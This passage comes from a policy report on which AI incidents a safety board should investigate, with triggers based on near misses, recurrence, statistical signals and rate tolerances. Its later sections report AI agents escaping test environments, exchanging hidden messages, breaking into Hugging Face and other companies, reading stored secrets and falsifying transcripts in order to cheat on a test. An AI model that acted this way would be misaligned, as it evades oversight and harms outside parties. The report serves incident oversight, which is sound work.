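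Controllers at National already had too many warnings. The tower's conflict alert is audible in 18 of the controller's transmissions from the half hour before the collision. Homendy cites research by Allendoerfer and colleagues (2007), who examined 607 such alerts at 22 air traffic facilities and found that controllers did not respond to 44% of those near airports. The NTSB puts the share of nuisance alerts at 81% to 87% and warns that they may slow controllers' responses to the critical ones. Investigators who had to read every blocked command would probably react the same way.

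Defining a near miss more narrowly, with shorter distances, reduces the 15,214 encounters in the Washington data to 85, or about two a month, which one person could review. Instead of opening a case on each of the others, the board could count them automatically and investigate if they became more frequent or started to cluster.

Many near misses go unreported. The Army brigade's safety manager told investigators that its pilots had filed no reports of near midair collisions, and no hazard reports of any kind in the year before the accident. Research suggests that pilots' common reasons for not reporting include the effort involved, fear of the consequences and doubt that anything will improve.

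NASA's reporting system shows that people will report when they feel safe. Wei and Heim say it has received more than 2 million reports since it began in 1975. NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA generally cannot use the reports to punish anyone. But a railroad system modeled on it in the United States attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. AI developers, who compete fiercely and share little about their models, may behave more like the railroads.

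Software could do some of the reporting. A deployer's systems could notify the board whenever they blocked an irreversible command, so nobody would have to volunteer the information. The 874 automated reports in Washington are a reason not to rely on this alone, since someone still has to recognise what the reports mean. The board should also avoid ranking companies by the number of near misses they report, because the company with the best detection may report the most.

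### When is an odd output a near miss?

Reviewers can disagree about how close a close call was. An FAA safety manager told the NTSB that one reviewer's perception of a possible collision might differ from another's. In response, the NTSB recommended an objective definition of a close encounter and a public database of them. Aviation has distances to measure, but there is no equivalent measure of how close a chatbot's answer came to causing harm.

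People could also call almost any strange output from an AI system a near miss, since someone might have acted on it. Wei and Heim warn that product complaints can overwhelm a reporting system. A board could exclude most of them by requiring the notifier to identify the person or system at risk, the harm that would have followed, and what prevented it.

Suppose a chatbot recommends ten times the safe dose of a drug. If a nurse enters that dose for a patient and a pharmacist rejects it, the event is a near miss. If a student gets the same answer while revising for an exam, the answer is evidence of a hazard, because no patient was at risk. The board should keep the student's report, since the same fault produced both answers, but wouldn't open a case on that report alone.

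Some disputes would remain, especially over how well a safeguard would have worked. The company might claim that the pharmacist would always have caught the error, but the board could check how often pharmacists miss such errors.

### What AI rules require

There appears to be no general duty to report AI near misses. In the published version of their paper, Wei and Heim identify four jurisdictions that had adopted reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI by November 2025: China, the EU, California and South Korea. China's mandate requires companies to report illegal content even if it harmed no one, but such reports have little to do with safeguards that nearly failed. The EU counts an incident as serious only if one of its listed harms has occurred.

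California's clause on deceptive models comes closer. It would cover a model that evaded its developer's monitoring in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, even if someone caught it in time, but not a coding agent that openly tried to delete a customer's database before a lock stopped it.

In other industries, near-miss reporting is usually voluntary, and Wei and Heim find a consensus that people who report their own near misses should not be punished for it. An AI law could require companies to report a short list of events that they can recognise from their records, and leave all other reporting voluntary. The board could then use something like the ERC matrix to decide which reported events to investigate.

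## New failures and failures repeated across deployers

A risk matrix scores each event by itself, so a thousand blocked commands with one cause can look like a thousand small events. Novelty and recurrence triggers instead compare each event with earlier ones. A failure is new if nothing in the board's files matches it, and recurring if several earlier events do. Both triggers therefore depend on how staff decide whether two events match.

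### What counts as the same cause

Suppose coding agents delete live data at two companies in the same month. Gomez and colleagues would have a board compare incidents by three kinds of root cause, which they call technical, capability and contextual. Applied to the two deletions, the categories might work like this:

- **Technical:** both companies run the same version of the same agent, which responds to a full disk by clearing space without asking.
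- **Capability:** the agents come from different developers, but both have become good enough at searching file systems to find an administrator's password and use it.
- **Contextual:** the agents have nothing in common, but both companies let them work on live servers and rely on one busy engineer to approve every command.

Whether a failure counts as new or repeated depends on how broadly staff describe its cause. A description that includes the exact version, command and server settings will make almost every failure look new, while one as broad as "an AI agent did something nobody wanted" will make almost every failure look like a repeat. Staff could reasonably treat two failures as the same if a single change would have prevented both. A patch from one developer would have prevented both deletions in the technical example but not in the contextual one, where the companies would have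 to change how they supervise agents.

Staff have to do this before an investigation has established the cause, so they can match only on what the cause appears to be.

### How far back to look, and who can see the match

A longer time window produces more matches, and more of them are coincidences. At its recent pace, the AI Incident Database gains roughly 290 entries in six months. If staff sorted those into 50 types of cause, each type would contain about six entries on average, and nearly every failure would count as recurrent under a rule of "two in six months".

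Gomez and colleagues suggest different time windows for different kinds of cause. This makes sense because a fault in one version of a model may last only until the developer replaces that version, while a contextual cause can last for years. The near collision at Washington's National airport in 2013 and the collision in 2025 involved the same helicopter route, but a six-month window would not have connected them.

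Someone also needs to hold the records of both events. A deployer sees its own failures and a developer may see those of all its customers, but neither sees its competitors' failures. Gomez and colleagues add that for most types of incident, almost only developers can see the early warning signs, and they have the least incentive to report them.

Pooling developers' records would help, but it wouldn't reveal every pattern. Gomez and colleagues examined a group of influence campaigns linked to Russian military intelligence. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors had identified the pattern. The AI systems' records would not have shown it.

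### Is novelty enough to open a case?

HSIB, England's former health investigator, said its founding directions allowed it to investigate new or novel forms of harm or risk, as well as repeated or common harm and systemic problems with a significant impact in more than one setting. Gomez and colleagues rejected novelty as a criterion because it is not sufficient on its own. They thought their criteria for patterns and near misses already covered the parts of it that mattered.

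These positions conflict less than they seem to. HSIB's directions allowed it to look at new risks, whereas Gomez and colleagues were deciding which incidents need an international response. An unusual but harmless failure may not justify alerting foreign governments, but it could still justify a week of an investigator's time.

Still, the case against using novelty alone is strong. The hypothetical board from the start of this report hears of 600 events a year, 60 of them systemic and produced by 15 shared causes. Suppose each of the other 540 events has its own cause. A board that opened a case for every new cause would open 555 cases, 540 on one-off failures and only 15 on systemic ones. If each shared cause produced at least two events, a board that waited for a repeat would open only the 15 systemic cases.

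That comparison makes recurrence look better than it is, because it assumes that staff match every event correctly. It also leaves out the harm from waiting for a second event, which is small if an agent corrupts a spreadsheet but unacceptable if it helps somebody make a weapon. Novelty is therefore most useful in combination with potential harm, when a second failure would be unacceptable.

### The death in Tempe

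On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. It was the first known case of a self-driving car killing a pedestrian, and the NTSB investigated.

The NTSB found that Uber's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The operator in the driver's seat, who was supposed to watch the road and take over if needed, was looking at a phone. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also faulted Uber for assessing safety risks poorly, supervising its operators weakly, and lacking measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works.

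Either a novelty trigger or a trigger based on a single death would have opened this case. If the woman had stepped back soon enough to avoid harm, a severity trigger would not have applied. HSIB's directions would still have allowed an investigation of a new risk, and the criteria of Gomez and colleagues could have covered the event as a near miss that revealed a fault in other cars too. So even the harmless version doesn't show that a board needs a separate novelty trigger, if somebody reports near misses.

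The findings also show that one accident can involve both new and familiar failures. The software's blind spot was new, and a board that waited for a second case would have examined it only after another pedestrian was hit. The operator's inattention was a familiar problem. People in aviation had worried about automation complacency for decades, and the NTSB had already examined a driver's overreliance on automation in the fatal Tesla crash in Williston. Because the first event of its kind can have an old main cause, novelty is a better reason to take a first look than to commit a large team.

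The case of OpenAI's agents leaving messages on a dormant wiki is a better argument for using novelty as a criterion, because the event would rate low both for severity and as a near miss. It might count as a loss of control under Gomez and colleagues' criteria, on a broad reading of that term. Otherwise, its novelty is the main reason to investigate it.

### Adding small incidents together

The EU's rules for banks and other financial firms contain a working definition of recurrence. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), which fills in the details of DORA, a firm must treat several minor incidents as one major incident if:

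- they have happened at least twice within six months
- they have the same apparent root cause
- together they meet the criteria for a major incident.

Firms must check for such groups every month, although the smallest are exempt. They report each group in aggregated form under the European Commission's *Recurring ICT-related incidents* (2025). The European Commission's *Recurring incidents* (2024) sets out the same three-part test in EU cybersecurity law.

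Suppose a bank's AI fraud filter wrongly blocks payments on three days in the spring. Each incident affects a different 4% of the bank's clients and costs €40,000, which is below the thresholds of 10% of clients and €100,000. Together, the incidents affect 12% of clients and cost €120,000, which meets both thresholds and is enough to count as a major incident if payments are a critical service.

A board could copy most of this, but DORA's threshold for reputational impact is a poor guide to systemic failures. Any incident the media have covered meets that threshold, so two identical failures can be classified differently because a journalist heard about only one of them. The rule makes some sense for a regulator concerned about confidence in banks, but a safety board should leave it out.

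The more serious limitation is that each firm checks only its own incidents. If 40 banks bought the same fraud filter and it failed once at each, no bank would have two incidents to group. The EU's AI rules contain a similar restriction. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) quotes a definition that covers infringements with common features in at least three member states, but only if the same operator commits them. An AI board would have to group the incidents itself, using reports from every deployer.

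### Different models can make the same mistake

Grouping incidents by supplier would identify the shared fraud filter but miss failures common to models from different developers. There is good evidence that such failures exist.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues studied how often two language models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. They used results from two public leaderboards.

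| | Leaderboard run by Stanford | Leaderboard run by Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 60% | 42% |
| Same wrong answer if models guessed at random | 33% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models built on the same architecture. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

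In a further experiment, Kim and colleagues simulated employers that used language models to rank real résumés and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer instead used a randomly selected language model, about 20% got none. No employer would notice this from its own list, because each one rejects three-quarters of its applicants, so someone would have to combine all 20 lists to see the pattern.

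Multiple-choice tests differ from incidents such as an agent deleting a database, and the models tested are now old. Some of the agreement may also come from mistakes in the answer keys, which would mark several good models wrong for giving the same correct answer. Even so, the results are a reason to look for matching incidents across developers and to interpret the matches cautiously. If capable models tend to make the same errors anyway, finding the same error in two of them doesn't prove that they share a component or a supplier.

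### Waymo and the school buses

In September 2025, Waymo's driverless cars began passing school buses that had stopped for children, with red lights flashing and stop arms extended. NHTSA, the car safety regulator, opened an evaluation on 17 October. Its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, lists one media report from Atlanta and no injuries.

The NTSB opened its own case in January 2026. By then, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted about two dozen incidents, none involving a collision, according to Claims Journal (2026). In a statement in the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, the NTSB said it would investigate "a series of incidents" in Austin.

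Repetition appears to have prompted the case. Nobody had been hurt, and the NTSB's announcement concerned the series of events as a whole. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that a Waymo car hit a child in California on the day of the announcement, in a separate crash.

Publicity may also have played a part. The NTSB's highway office gives weight to new technology and public interest, and a case about self-driving cars and schoolchildren involves both. A less famous company might have needed more than two dozen incidents to get the same attention.

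The case also shows how hard it is to match the causes of different incidents. Waymo explained the early incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way, and moved on. Waymo's engineers found the problem in October while investigating a rise in the rate of such events. The company updated the affected cars between 5 and 17 November and formally recalled the software, which ran in 3,067 vehicles, in December.

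On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin passed another school bus, apparently for a different reason. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus.

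A rule like DORA's, which requires the same apparent root cause, would probably have put the January event in a separate group from the September ones. A board might then have closed the first group once Waymo fixed the software. The NTSB instead grouped the events by what the cars did, and it later added an incident from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

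That choice now looks right. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the regulator began to examine whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. It therefore seems safer to match events by behaviour when opening a case and let the investigators determine the causes.

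The NTSB has yet to determine the probable cause, and Waymo maintains that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. A researcher interviewed by KQED, who had looked into the Austin cases, thought the cars were not entirely at fault in every case. The pattern is still just as worth explaining.

The pattern was also unusually easy to see because Waymo both builds and operates its cars, and Austin's school buses carry cameras that record anyone who drives past a stop arm. If a coding agent fails once at each of 40 companies, nobody has equivalent recordings, so a board would have to find the pattern in reports from people who don't know about each other.

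### Finding a pattern without knowing how many people use a system

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that many reporting systems don't deliberately combine their reports, and that these systems seem to have had little impact beyond individual cases.

Drug regulators combine the reports they receive of suspected side effects, but they often don't know how many people took each drug, so they can't calculate how often a side effect occurs. One of their standard tools, the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), uses only the reports. It shows whether a particular complaint makes up a larger share of the reports about one drug than of the reports about all the others.

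An AI board could do the same with systems in place of drugs. Suppose it has 2,000 reports about coding agents:

| | Unwanted deletion | Any other problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | *a* = 30 | *b* = 170 | 200 |
| All other agents | *c* = 90 | *d* = 1,710 | 1,800 |

The ratio is

PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c* / (*c* + *d*)] = (30/200) ÷ (90/1,800) = 0.15 ÷ 0.05 = 3.

Deletions make up three times as large a share of the reports about agent A as of the reports about other agents. A common rule of thumb in drug safety treats a result as a signal if this ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and a chi-squared statistic, which measures how surprising the difference would be if it were due to chance, is at least 4. The chi-squared statistic here is about 32, so agent A's deletions would easily qualify as a signal.

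The board wouldn't need to know how many people use agent A, which is a great advantage when developers don't publish that number. But publicity can create a signal. If 20 of the 30 deletion reports came in because of one viral news story, the ratio without them would be (10/180) ÷ 0.05, or about 1.1, and there would be no signal.

Complaints about other faults can also hide a signal. If agent A had a second fault that produced 400 more reports, deletions would account for 30 of 600 reports, or 5%, and the ratio would drop to 1 even though the agent was deleting just as much as before.

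### Testing each report as it arrives

Recalculating the ratio every week would also make a false alarm likely over several years, because each check has a small chance of producing one. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, adapted a kind of test that allows for continual checking. They designed it to find groups of people whom a system harms unusually often, but a board could equally define each group as the users of one AI system.

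Unlike the PRR, the test requires each group's share of all users, *μ*₀. The board chooses a factor *β* and tests whether the group's share of reports is greater than *βμ*₀. If agent A has 10% of users and *β* is 2, the board tests whether agent A accounts for more than 20% of reports.

In the version of the test that performed best overall, the board in effect bets on each new report. It starts with $1 of imaginary money and multiplies it, after every report, by

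1 + *λ*(*x* − *βμ*₀),

where *x* is 1 if the report concerns agent A and 0 if it doesn't, and *λ* is the size of the bet. Dai and colleagues adjust *λ* as reports come in, but the idea is easier to follow with *λ* fixed at 0.5. A report about agent A then multiplies the money by 1.4, and any other report multiplies it by 0.9.

If exactly 20% of reports concern agent A, the board can expect only to break even on this bet, since 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1. If half of them do, the board's money grows quickly, reaching 1.4²⁰ × 0.9²⁰, or about $102, after 20 reports about agent A and 20 about other agents.

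The board raises an alarm when the money reaches the number of groups divided by the accepted false-alarm risk. With ten agents and a 10% risk, the threshold is 10 ÷ 0.1 = $100, which the money reaches at about the 40th report. The 10% limit applies to all ten agents together, however long the test runs, because someone who makes only fair bets is unlikely ever to multiply their money a hundredfold.

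Dai and colleagues tried the test on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. With *β* at 2, the test would have singled out men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports. The studies that established the risk probably came later and used more reports. But the exercise depends on hindsight, because somebody first had to decide to look at myocarditis.

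A second trial, on mortgage refusals at three large US lenders in 2019, was harder. Dai and colleagues had to simulate which rejected applicants would complain. With *β* at 1.2, the test needed roughly 400 to 640 reports on average to identify a group with a raised risk, depending on who complained. With *β* at 1.8, it needed about 4,600 to 16,400. A board would do better to start with a low *β* and raise it, which the method allows. The test also finds a large group sooner than a small one with the same excess risk, so a little-used AI system could fail for longer before the board noticed.

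Publicity can still cause false alarms, because an alarm shows only that people report a system unusually often, not that it fails unusually often. Dai and colleagues show that if a system's users are at most *b* times as likely as average to report a given amount of harm, their true risk is at least *β*/*b* times the average. With *β* at 1.75 and *b* at 1.25, the true risk is at least 1.4 times the average. But if a news story made agent A's users three times as likely to report, a *β* of 2 would guarantee only that their risk was at least two-thirds of the average, which is no evidence of a fault. Before opening a case on a signal, staff should check whether the reports began before the press coverage.

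Both methods also miss failures that are equally common in every system, because they look for a system that differs from the others. If every coding agent deletes files equally often, agent A's ratio is 1 and the betting test never raises an alarm. Since the most capable models tend to make the same mistakes, the failures that affect the most people could be the ones these methods miss. To find those, a board has to look at how common a harm is overall.

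### Harms that never start or stop

Some harms recur so often that counting repeats doesn't help a board decide what to examine. At the peak, Grok users were producing a sexualised image of someone without that person's consent about every half second, so a second event would have satisfied DORA's rule before anyone could report the first.

This is a standing condition, like the discrimination that made it harder for temporary NHS staff to speak up. Gomez and colleagues found that such a harm permanently meets some of the criteria in an escalation scheme, including those for spread across borders, so a board can't use those criteria to decide when to act.

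Grok is the easier of their two main examples. Thousands of people made the images without coordinating, but they all used the same feature of one company's product. A board could open a single case on why the company released the feature with so few restrictions, without examining each image.

Psychological harm from chatbots has no such starting point. OpenAI puts the share of ChatGPT users at risk in an ordinary week at 0.07%. Gomez and colleagues also cite a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, in which fewer than one in 1,000 showed a severe potential for disempowerment, roughly the weakening of a person's own judgement or control. But the share rose between late 2024 and late 2025. A board would want to know about a slow rise like that, which no single conversation would reveal.

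### Opening a case when a rate leaves its limits

For these harms, Gomez and colleagues propose tolerances like the ones banks set for fraud. The trigger would be a sudden jump in the rate of a harm, a sustained rise over a set period, or the crossing of a fixed limit.

A tolerance has to allow for chance. Suppose a developer checks a random sample of a million users every week and normally finds 700, or 0.07%, who show signs of a crisis. By chance alone, the count would usually vary by about 26 (the square root of 700) either way. If the board set its limit at three times that variation, it would open a case when the count passed about 780, or 0.078%. If a new model raised the true rate to 0.09%, the count would almost certainly exceed the limit in the first week.

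A small company with 20,000 users would expect 14 such people a week, with a normal variation of nearly 4. Its limit would be about 25 people, or 0.126%, so the rate would have to rise by around 80% before the board could be reasonably sure anything had changed. Companies this small would have to pool their figures to detect a smaller rise.

The board could also miss a harm that grows slowly. If it reset the normal rate every month, a harm that grew by 2% a month would never look abnormal, although it would double in about three years. Keeping the original baseline would reveal the growth. If the rate was too high from the start, the board would need a fixed limit on the harm itself. The Bank of England similarly requires financial firms to state the point at which disruption to an important service becomes intolerable.

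The main objection to the proposal is that the baselines don't exist. OpenAI counts risk factors for mental illness and Anthropic counts potential disempowerment, so nobody can add the two counts or say which company's users are worse off. Gomez and colleagues point out that banks could use tolerances only after agreeing on what to call each type of loss. Until AI companies do the same, each developer in effect sets its own baseline, and it has little reason to publish a figure that could trigger an investigation of its own products.

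This is a good reason not to make tolerances the only way to open a case on a standing condition. HSSIB didn't wait for a baseline before investigating whether temporary staff felt able to raise concerns. An AI board could likewise choose to investigate chatbots and mental health, use its legal powers to get comparable figures from each developer, and publish the first baseline as one of its findings.

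## Incidents inside frontier AI laboratories

An internal incident is one that arises in a developer's own training, testing or internal use of a model. Developers train and test AI models for months before releasing them, and they use some models only inside the company. A board can't ask about these models if it doesn't know they exist, whereas it can ask developers for comparable figures on chatbots and mental health because the chatbots are publicly known.

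Suppose an agent gets out of its test environment, explores the developer's network for an hour, and stops. Nobody is hurt and nothing is lost, so a severity trigger wouldn't apply. The event might count as a near miss, but only the developer's staff could report it. A rule that counts failures across deployers wouldn't cover it either, because an unreleased model has no deployers.

An incident inside a laboratory could still have a systemic cause. A behavior that a model learns in training may also appear in the models the company sells, and other developers use similar training methods and tests.

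### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the best-documented internal incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a July 2026 test of how well several OpenAI models could exploit software flaws. The agents were looking for information that would help them cheat on the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the tests ran with weaker safeguards than the company's products have. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but agents got online and exchanged messages. The activity came mainly from a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release.

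The dates below come from OpenAI's account and from Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves the first known message for other agents |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; staff on call trace it to agents using the message board and let the test continue |
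| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident, makes repairs and resumes testing |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has been attacked |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity, and staff connect it to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and the public |

OpenAI had about six weeks to act between the late May sighting and the break-in. But the leaders who handled the 5 July incident didn't know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. As with the helicopter route in Washington, the people who could have responded to the warnings either did not receive them or did not recognise what they meant. OpenAI also had software that monitored its agents' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that the software's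 current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

Sabin reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into systems belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and an account at another service. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from its security monitoring tool. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

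Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible, according to Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*. So the public first heard about the attack from the victim. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, there would have been no outside victim to announce anything. OpenAI might have disclosed the incident anyway, since on 20 July it revealed that it had shut down another internal model that had left its test environment. But Booth reports that OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the Hugging Face attack, because the thresholds in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are too high. (OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, under the separate European rules.)

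Training was part of the cause. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment during one training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had reinforced this behaviour. The test made the problem worse, because no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Any developer that rewards persistence and sets impossible tasks could have the same problem.

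### What the outside reviewers could examine

OpenAI invited three researchers to study the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They set out their terms in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and took no payment. OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the scope and terms of their work. They write that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

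The three reviewers had only six days on site. OpenAI shared more than a thousand transcripts, so if they had divided them equally and done nothing else, each would have read about 55 a day. They had an OpenAI model do much of the reading. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, point out that the same model had taken part in the incident. The transcripts weren't entirely reliable either, since agents had falsified parts of about 7% of those the reviewers evaluated, though only on a small scale.

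The company also controlled what the reviewers saw. They got much more complete data only near the end, and one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that their understanding of events then "shifted greatly". They had no access to the unreleased model that ran 95% of the agents. The review covered 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first warning in late May and the agents' later activity inside OpenAI.

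The review also excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. It therefore explains a good deal about what the agents did, but not why people who saw signs of trouble let the tests go on. OpenAI worked with other outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, but the published account of the missed warnings is OpenAI's own. A safety board would probably have given as much attention to why the tests continued as to the agents. After the death in Tempe, the NTSB examined Uber's supervision of its operators as well as its software.

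Even this limited review was useful because it found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face, when earlier accounts had suggested one or two (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). A board that had rated the incident on the first public account would have badly underestimated it. Wijk and colleagues called the exercise an excellent precedent, but OpenAI didn't have to let anyone in, and the next company may be less willing.

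### Similar incidents at other companies

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. A contractor had accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) report in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the models stole data in one case and planted malware in another, and that Anthropic had not noticed at the time. Sabin reports that Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during testing.

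Anthropic discovered an earlier incident more or less by luck. According to Booth, one of its researchers was having lunch in a park when an email arrived from Mythos, a model that was supposed to be confined to the company's systems. Anthropic disclosed the incident in April.

There are probably many more incidents. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of others across the major AI companies. A board can't apply any trigger for investigation to incidents it doesn't know about, and Anthropic's three break-ins went unreported for months.

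In the break-ins at both OpenAI and Anthropic, agents capable of hacking were in test environments that were less isolated than staff believed. If Anthropic had noticed its cases when they happened and reported them to a board, the board could have asked every other developer to check its own test environments, and OpenAI might have found its problem before July. A recurrence trigger can therefore work for internal incidents, but only if someone collects the reports and compares them across developers.

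### Reporting a loss of control before anyone is hurt

In July 2026, members of the US Congress from both parties proposed a reporting duty that would cover some harmless events. Their bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a "critical safety incident" as any of these:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
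- loss of control of a model
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

Only the second requires harm. California's SB 53 has a similar list, but it requires actual harm in every case except deception.

The bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. An incident report must state whether it involved internal use, so the drafters evidently had unreleased models in mind. Large developers would also have to send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

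The bill is weak here because it doesn't define "loss of control". On a broad reading, a developer loses control whenever an agent leaves its test environment. A company could reply that it never lost control because its staff could have switched the agent off. The choice of reading affects the reporting deadline, because developers must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. The table shows when a report on OpenAI's agents would have been due, depending on when the company recognised a loss of control.

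| OpenAI recognises a loss of control | Report due | Time from the Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Around the end of May | About six weeks before |
| 27 June | 30 June | 11 days before |
| 5 July | 8 July | 3 days before |
| 20 July | 23 July | 12 days after |

On the latest of these dates, the government would have received the report two days after OpenAI told the public. A trigger that does not require harm is therefore much more useful if its wording covers the first unauthorised access to the internet. A board could define loss of control to include any case where an agent reaches a system or network its developer meant to keep it from. Staff could check whether a case meets this definition by looking at the developer's settings.

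Even then, the bill provides only for notification. A Commerce Department official would have to review each report from a developer, but wouldn't have to find out why the incident happened.

The bill does not appear to have become law. Members introduced it on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows only its referral to two committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

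### Counting any event that undermines a safety claim

Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, which tests AI models, suggests a broader definition of an incident in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025). Before releasing a model, a developer would write a safety case covering threats to national security. This document argues that the system is safe enough and backs each claim with evidence. An incident would be any event that weakens one of those claims. For example, if a developer claimed that its model can't help a non-expert attack critical infrastructure, and then found someone using it to attack an electricity substation, it would have to report this within 24 hours.

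Other industries already report safeguard failures even when no harm is imminent. In 2024, a US nuclear plant notified its regulator that a secondary containment structure, which helps keep radiation in after a meltdown, had not worked for eight hours, although there was no sign that a meltdown was coming. Laboratories that do certain genetic research must report an organism's escape from containment even if it was never close to making anyone ill.

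Ortega's proposal covers only models that the public can use, though he notes that developers could in principle write such cases for internal use too. Suppose OpenAI had written one for its July tests, with three claims:

1. Agents in these tests cannot reach the internet.
2. Agents working on separate tasks cannot communicate with each other.
3. If an agent does something dangerous, monitoring will alert staff in time to stop it.

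The internal team's observations in late May contradict the first two claims. Staff would have had to report them without first having to decide whether the behavior was harmful or whether they had lost control. The third claim was false from the start of the tests, because the monitoring software wasn't running on them. Someone checking the claims against the actual set-up could have found that before any agent misbehaved.

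Deciding whether an event "weakens" a claim is harder when the evidence is ambiguous, and Ortega leaves the standard of evidence open. Suppose staff are 99% sure that a test environment has no route to the internet. An alarm goes off in 1% of tests if the environment is sealed and in 50% if it isn't. After one alarm, the odds that it is sealed fall from 99 to 1 to

99 × (0.01 ÷ 0.50) = 1.98 to 1,

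or about 66%. The alarm is still more likely to be false than real, but it has weakened the claim a great deal. On a strict reading of the definition, even an alarm that lowered confidence from 99% to 98% would be an incident. A board would have to set a limit, for example by requiring a report when confidence falls below 90%, and the developer would be supplying most of the numbers.

A developer could also cheat by making few claims, or vague ones, so that it has few incidents to report. Ortega suggests that a government agency could review each safety case and require certain broad claims, such as that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable cyber risk. For internal incidents, the agency could require every developer to include the three claims above. If events at two developers then contradicted the same claim, the board would have good reason to suspect a shared cause.

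The FRONTIER Act's list is short and would be easier to enforce than a definition based on safety cases, once someone defined loss of control. A safety case can cover failures that no legislator has thought of, but only if a developer has thought of them, and using one would produce many more reports. Ortega doesn't propose criteria for choosing which of those reports to investigate, so his definition works better for deciding which incidents to report than which to investigate.

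### Objections to a trigger without harm

Companies that run huge numbers of agents will have many minor incidents. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models had escaped from test environments before and that the company always tried to patch the gaps. A board that fully investigated every such escape would have no time for other work. According to The Decoder, METR proposes that companies log all these incidents and investigate only the most serious in depth.

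Someone still has to decide which incidents are serious, and on 27 June OpenAI's staff decided that a test could continue. A board should be able to check how a company sorts its incidents. Suppose a company marks 5,000 log entries as trivial in a year, and the board's staff read 100 of them at random. If 2% of the entries were actually serious, the staff would have a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, chance of finding at least one. Finding one would be enough to show that the sorting was unreliable, and the check would take a few days.

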